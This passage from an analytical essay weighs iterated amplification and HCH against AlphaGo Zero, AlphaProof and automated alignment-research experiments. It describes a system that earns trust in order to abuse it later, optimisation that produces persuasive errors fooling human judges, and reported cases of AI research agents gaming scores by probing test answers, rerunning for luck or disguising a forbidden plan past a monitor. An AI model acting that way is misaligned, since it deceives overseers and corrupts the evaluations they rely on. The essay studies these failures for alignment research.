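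This gap is mostly harmless for a proof, because a valid proof establishes its theorem whatever its author knew, but it can be dangerous for a program or a plan. Yudkowsky's essay gives the example of a program that solves Rubik's cubes and also manipulates the computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals. Tests can show that the program solves the cube, but not that its designer optimised it for nothing else. Christiano's remedy is a smarter overseer that can inspect the reasoning of the system it is checking. Such an overseer needs much of what the finder knows, and sampling against a verifier doesn't provide that knowledge.

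A defender of universality proposed a weaker requirement, that HCH may rely on an intuition simply because it works. If a Ramanujan-like system has been right about every claim HCH could check, HCH can infer that it will be right about others too. Wei Dai objected that the system might instead give true answers only when HCH can check them. Both hypotheses predict the same results on checkable claims, so no number of successful checks can change the odds between them. A system that was earning trust in order to abuse it later would produce the same record.

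### Where AlphaGo Zero and AlphaProof get their signal

AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, is the best-known example of a cycle like iterated amplification. It learns to suggest moves and to estimate who will win from a given position. To choose a move, it runs 1,600 steps of tree search guided by these suggestions and estimates, and usually finds a better move than its first suggestion. Training then teaches it to suggest the move the search chose. Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, describes the search as the amplification step and the training as distillation. Each improvement in the suggestions also improves the search, so the moves AlphaGo Zero is trained to suggest keep getting better.

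AlphaProof fits this description too, with tactics in place of moves. But AlphaGo Zero learns from the moves its search chose in every game, including games it lost through poor play. AlphaProof learns tactics from proofs that Lean has accepted, so it doesn't learn bad tactics from searches that end in a mistake.

Christiano hoped that letting an already well-meaning system think for longer might make it both smarter and better *aligned*, meaning that it tries to do what people want. He did not propose tree search itself as the way to amplify. If a system used tree search to pursue a simple goal in the real world, the search would not preserve alignment, because the system would exploit any error in the stated goal.

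Another advantage of Go came up in the discussion of Christiano's post. A game always ends with a winner, even if both players move at random, so AlphaGo Zero always has something to learn from. One participant agreed in reply that this makes AlphaGo Zero better grounded than iterated amplification. AlphaProof falls between the two. Random tactics almost never finish a proof, so it may get no signal from a hard theorem, but any signal it does get from Lean is almost certainly correct.

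Yudkowsky's essay attributes AlphaGo's alignment to this outside signal. Suppose a network's Go moves improve somewhat when it runs for longer, and a second network is trained to jump directly to the state the first one reaches after 100 steps. Without an outside signal showing which moves win, repeating this many times can only lead to the moves the first network would eventually have settled on. Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but expected that people who think for long enough will reach good enough answers.

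According to OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), iterated amplification has to build a training signal from scratch, whereas *expert iteration*, the method behind AlphaGo Zero, strengthens one that already exists. To teach a system to defend a computer network, for example, people would first show it how to do very small tasks, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. Then they would split slightly larger tasks into pieces it could already do, and train it on the combined answers. Eventually, someone might split the whole job into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and possible interactions between the two.

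Besides the reshuffling task described earlier, OpenAI tried this on four other simple tasks, such as finding the shortest route between two points in a network. For the route task, the model learned only from a procedure for joining short routes into longer ones. On all five tasks, the model did about as well as one trained on the correct answers. But unlike the procedure for joining routes, people's judgements about computer security would not be exact.

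AlphaProof is therefore strong evidence that a cycle of search and training can improve a system greatly when an outside check removes the errors. It gives almost no evidence on whether people can build such a check out of their own small judgements, because it had Lean from the start.

### Sampling is not decomposition

In best-of-n sampling, every try takes on the whole problem. More tries raise the chance that one succeeds, but they don't divide the work, so even a million can't solve a problem that is too large for any single try. Factored cognition rests on the claim that small pieces of thinking can add up to more than any one worker could manage.

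In *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, Ought, an organisation that has studied factored cognition, describes several ways to combine workers who have only 15 minutes each. In *iteration*, each worker improves the previous worker's notes. In *recursion*, a worker hands out subquestions. To multiply 351 by 5,019, for example, a worker could ask others for 300 × 5,019 and 51 × 5,019, then add their answers. *Pointers* let a worker pass on a whole book without reading it.

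The main cases divide the work in different ways, so they support different parts of Christiano's proposal.

| Case | How the system divides the work | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n on coding tasks | Many tries at the whole problem | Sampling can supply a rare step if the tests are sound |
| FunSearch and AlphaEvolve | Repeated revision of earlier programs | Short calls can build on one another's work |
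| AlphaProof | Separate subgoals, then training on finished proofs | Decomposition and distillation can work with an exact check |
| AlphaProof Nexus on problem 125 | Lemmas that the model chose | A model can find a useful split of a research problem |
| Navier–Stokes run | Groups of agents that shared ideas | Large groups can make progress on a very hard problem |

Problem 125 is the case closest to factored cognition, but the insight was already in the choice of lemmas, and one capable model chose them while looking at the whole problem. The case shows that a good split makes the pieces easy, but it doesn't show that many weaker reasoners could have found that split.

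Lean checked each lemma and also checked that the lemmas together imply the theorem. Most other decompositions lack that second guarantee. If a city divides a transit plan into routes, costs and safety, nobody can check mechanically that good answers to all three make a good plan.

Without such checks, errors accumulate. Ought warns that the chance of at least one failure rises with the number of calls, so a system has to amplify reliability along with capability. If the final answer depends on all 1,000 calls and each is right 99.9% of the time, the answer is right only about 37% of the time.

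The size of the pieces matters too. One participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay thought that large teams of scientists who each worked for a week might eventually match any human intellectual progress, but that scientists who each worked for ten minutes could not, unless they became "human transistors" inside a machine they didn't understand. A week gives a newcomer time to absorb what others have found and add something, but if each person has only ten minutes, most of the knowledge must stay spread across many people, none of whom sees it as a whole. Christiano replied by asking which kinds of knowledge can't be spread out this way, and argued that anything people can write formally can be.

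Neither the Navier–Stokes run nor AlphaProof shows that reasoners with little time and little training can get such results by cooperating. The Navier–Stokes agents each did a large amount of work, producing about 13 million tokens on average. If a token is three-quarters of a word, that is nearly ten million words, which would take a person about 650 hours to read at 250 words a minute. AlphaProof's tactics are tiny steps, but the network that chooses them has trained on millions of statements.

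Direct tests with people have gone slowly. In 2018 Christiano thought there was a good chance that people could learn to break a task like inventing Hessian-free optimisation into tiny pieces, and he expected good demonstrations within a year or two. Two years later, he reported reasonable progress on easier questions in physics, but much less than hoped.

### When people are the verifier

Suppose a tree of people, or a model trained to imitate such a tree, judges the proposals. If the judge only accepts or rejects each proposal, the false-acceptance formula still applies. If it ranks the proposals and picks the one it ranks highest, a large search can do worse than a small one.

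Say that one proposal in a thousand is right, and one in ten thousand is wrong but so persuasive that the judges prefer it to a right one. They can spot all other errors. The search then succeeds only if it finds at least one right proposal and no persuasive error. With *p* for the share of right proposals and *q* for the share of persuasive errors, this happens with probability

(1 − *q*)ⁿ − (1 − *p* − *q*)ⁿ.

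The success rate is about 9% with 100 proposals and rises to a peak of about 72% near 2,400. It then falls to 37% with 10,000 proposals and is practically zero with 100,000. No proposer has to intend deception for this to happen, because the ranking selects whatever the judges find most convincing. As the number of samples grew, the accuracy of reward models on BigBench-Hard fell in the same way.

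Training makes this worse by raising *q*. Yudkowsky expected that a system much smarter than its judges would learn to manipulate them if it were trained to win their approval. Christiano agreed that a group of well-meaning people can carry out a search whose results none of them want, and that amplification works only if it raises capability without such a search. They disagreed about how much hard thinking people can divide among themselves, which determines how often the group would need to search.

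Yudkowsky was interested in iterated amplification mainly because a perfect imitation of a person has that person's values and no hidden aims. (Christiano thought perfect imitation implausible and relied on other safeguards.) A search for whatever people approve of does not imitate anyone. So if the tree has to search each time it would otherwise need a flash of insight, it loses some of that protection on the hardest problems.

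One defence is to let each judge see very little. A message of fewer than 100 bits, or about a dozen characters, has little room for an elaborate, misleading argument. Ought describes a related scheme called *meta-execution*, in which people handle a message through pointers and examine it piece by piece, so that nobody has to look at a whole that might mislead them. But judges then can't use any skill that depends on taking in the whole at once. A mathematician who can see that a long proof is on the wrong track may not be able to do so from a dozen characters.

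Adding more judges helps only if their mistakes differ, and HCH consists of copies of one person. The copies might ask different subquestions, so some could notice what others had missed. But if that person has a blind spot that no subquestion exposes, a larger tree will have the same blind spot.

Mennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, shows that Go programs can differ in both capability and alignment, a distinction that is easy to overlook because people usually measure success in Go by games won. A program that tries to win but usually loses is aligned but weak. A program that uses tree search to reach positions that are good by some arbitrary standard can be capable without being aligned.

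AlphaGo Zero can briefly resemble the second program. If it mistakenly rates a bad position highly, its search will favor moves that lead there. But searching further ahead reveals that play from there goes badly, which lowers the rating. Mennen concludes that tree search improves both capability and alignment, while training the network to copy the search loses a little of each. Iterated amplification could work the same way. Distillation could be imperfect as long as the next round of amplification corrected the damage.

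AlphaProof meets this condition because Lean filters its training data. Nothing in HCH exposes errors the way a lost game does. If distillation biases the model slightly toward persuasive arguments, the people in the next round will judge with that model's help and may find the same arguments persuasive. Mennen's condition could still hold if people are better at noticing such errors than the model is at producing them, but the cases don't show that they are.

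### Alignment research with a score

Some researchers have turned parts of alignment research into problems with a score, so that AI agents can search for solutions. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, chose the problem of training a strong model with help only from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for an AI smarter than they are. The score is the share of the gap between them that a training method recovers:

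(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

The ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. With a teacher at 60%, a student at 75% and a ceiling of 80%, the score is 0.75, because the student gains 15 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods on a task about which of two chatbot replies people prefer, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings, and they reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. The agents did much better when each started with a different vague direction, because otherwise they soon settled on similar ideas.

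The gains transferred unevenly. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary by Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on a mathematics task and 0.47 on a coding task. Another top method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. One of the leading methods, when the team tried it on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, produced an improvement within the noise.

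The agents also found ways to raise the score that none of the researchers had predicted:

- On the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher.
- On the coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge and read off which ones worked.
- Some agents tried many random starting values, kept the luckiest result and used it to train the next model.
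- Others changed the prediction on one test question at a time and watched the score, which revealed the correct answer.

Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified these entries. It suggests that a large volume of ideas may "brute force" discoveries that would otherwise take a researcher with unusually good taste, and that evaluation could then become the main bottleneck. The results for this problem support that. But the researchers could calculate the score only because they already had the correct answers. People who have to supervise an AI smarter than themselves won't have those answers, so they can't measure how much of the gap they have recovered. The study shows that agents can search for better ways to supervise when the correct answers are available for scoring.

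In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a way to retrain a small open model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. The score combined three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which made it harder to get a high score by exploiting a single benchmark. A method that closed 90% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and 0% on a third scored zero, whereas an ordinary average would have given it 60%.

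The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. All ten also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Results from searching on only one benchmark did not generalise.

Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison was uneven because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues also note that the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts, so part of it is luck. If 150 equally good methods had scores with a standard deviation of three points, the best would score about eight points above the average. The results on the unseen benchmark and the larger models are better evidence that the gains are real.

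A check on general ability was supposed to exclude methods that damaged the model. With the sample sizes used, it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points on an instruction-following test. Scores on that test fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but because all ten scores fell, the methods probably do some harm to this ability.

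A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26, an agent ran the same method again in the hope of a luckier score. In others, agents copied the format of the benchmarks into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. The true number could be higher, because the monitor was the same model as the agents and may overlook the same things. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its behaviour, and none was a winning method.

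In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 searched for data to train an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This result is the most relevant to amplification because a weaker system helped to align a stronger one, but it is also the most open to persuasive errors. The search optimised the score from Petri, a tool in which AI models interview and grade another model, whereas the main experiments had used Petri as an independent test. The 65% may therefore include some behaviour that merely looks good to an AI judge.

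### Why laboratories trained against verifiers

Language models have improved without anything like HCH. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford research group AIGI, explains that until about 2023 most progress came from training ever larger models to predict text. Laboratories then added large amounts of reinforcement learning, often with verifiable rewards in mathematics and programming.

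Wei Dai asked why they had gained more from this than from amplifying models that had already learned from nearly everything people have written. Three explanations seemed possible. Language models might reason badly in some way that researchers can fix. Human reasoning might have the same limits, in which case HCH would never have worked. Or perhaps no reasoner can reach every level of ability just by thinking for longer.

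One respondent accepted that the models have a fixable defect but thought HCH has a deeper problem, because reasoning can't make up for missing evidence. Looking at the world often takes much less work than deducing what it must be like. In chaotic systems such as the weather, small measurement errors grow until no amount of thought can recover the answer.

The same respondent pointed out that training against verifiers already contains much of the amplification cycle. A model works something out slowly, and training then teaches it to do so faster. Another answer was that this cycle cannot start without a good sense of which ideas are worth trying. Mathematics and programming offer far more checkable examples from which to learn that sense than other fields do.

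The laboratories' choice also has a practical explanation. A laboratory with a set of tests can begin training at once, whereas amplification needs people who can split up hard questions and judge the pieces. The choice therefore shows which method was easier to scale, but is only weak evidence about whether HCH could work.

Missing evidence explains less about mathematics than about other fields. Lean gives a prover no information about the outside world. It catches errors, and its verdicts show which kinds of argument tend to succeed, but a perfectly careful reasoner with enough time could work out the same things alone. The gains from verifiers in mathematics therefore suggest that the models were unreliable or poorly guided, not that reasoning had reached a limit. A transit plan lacks some evidence that copies of a person can't supply by thinking, such as how many people will use an unbuilt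 line.
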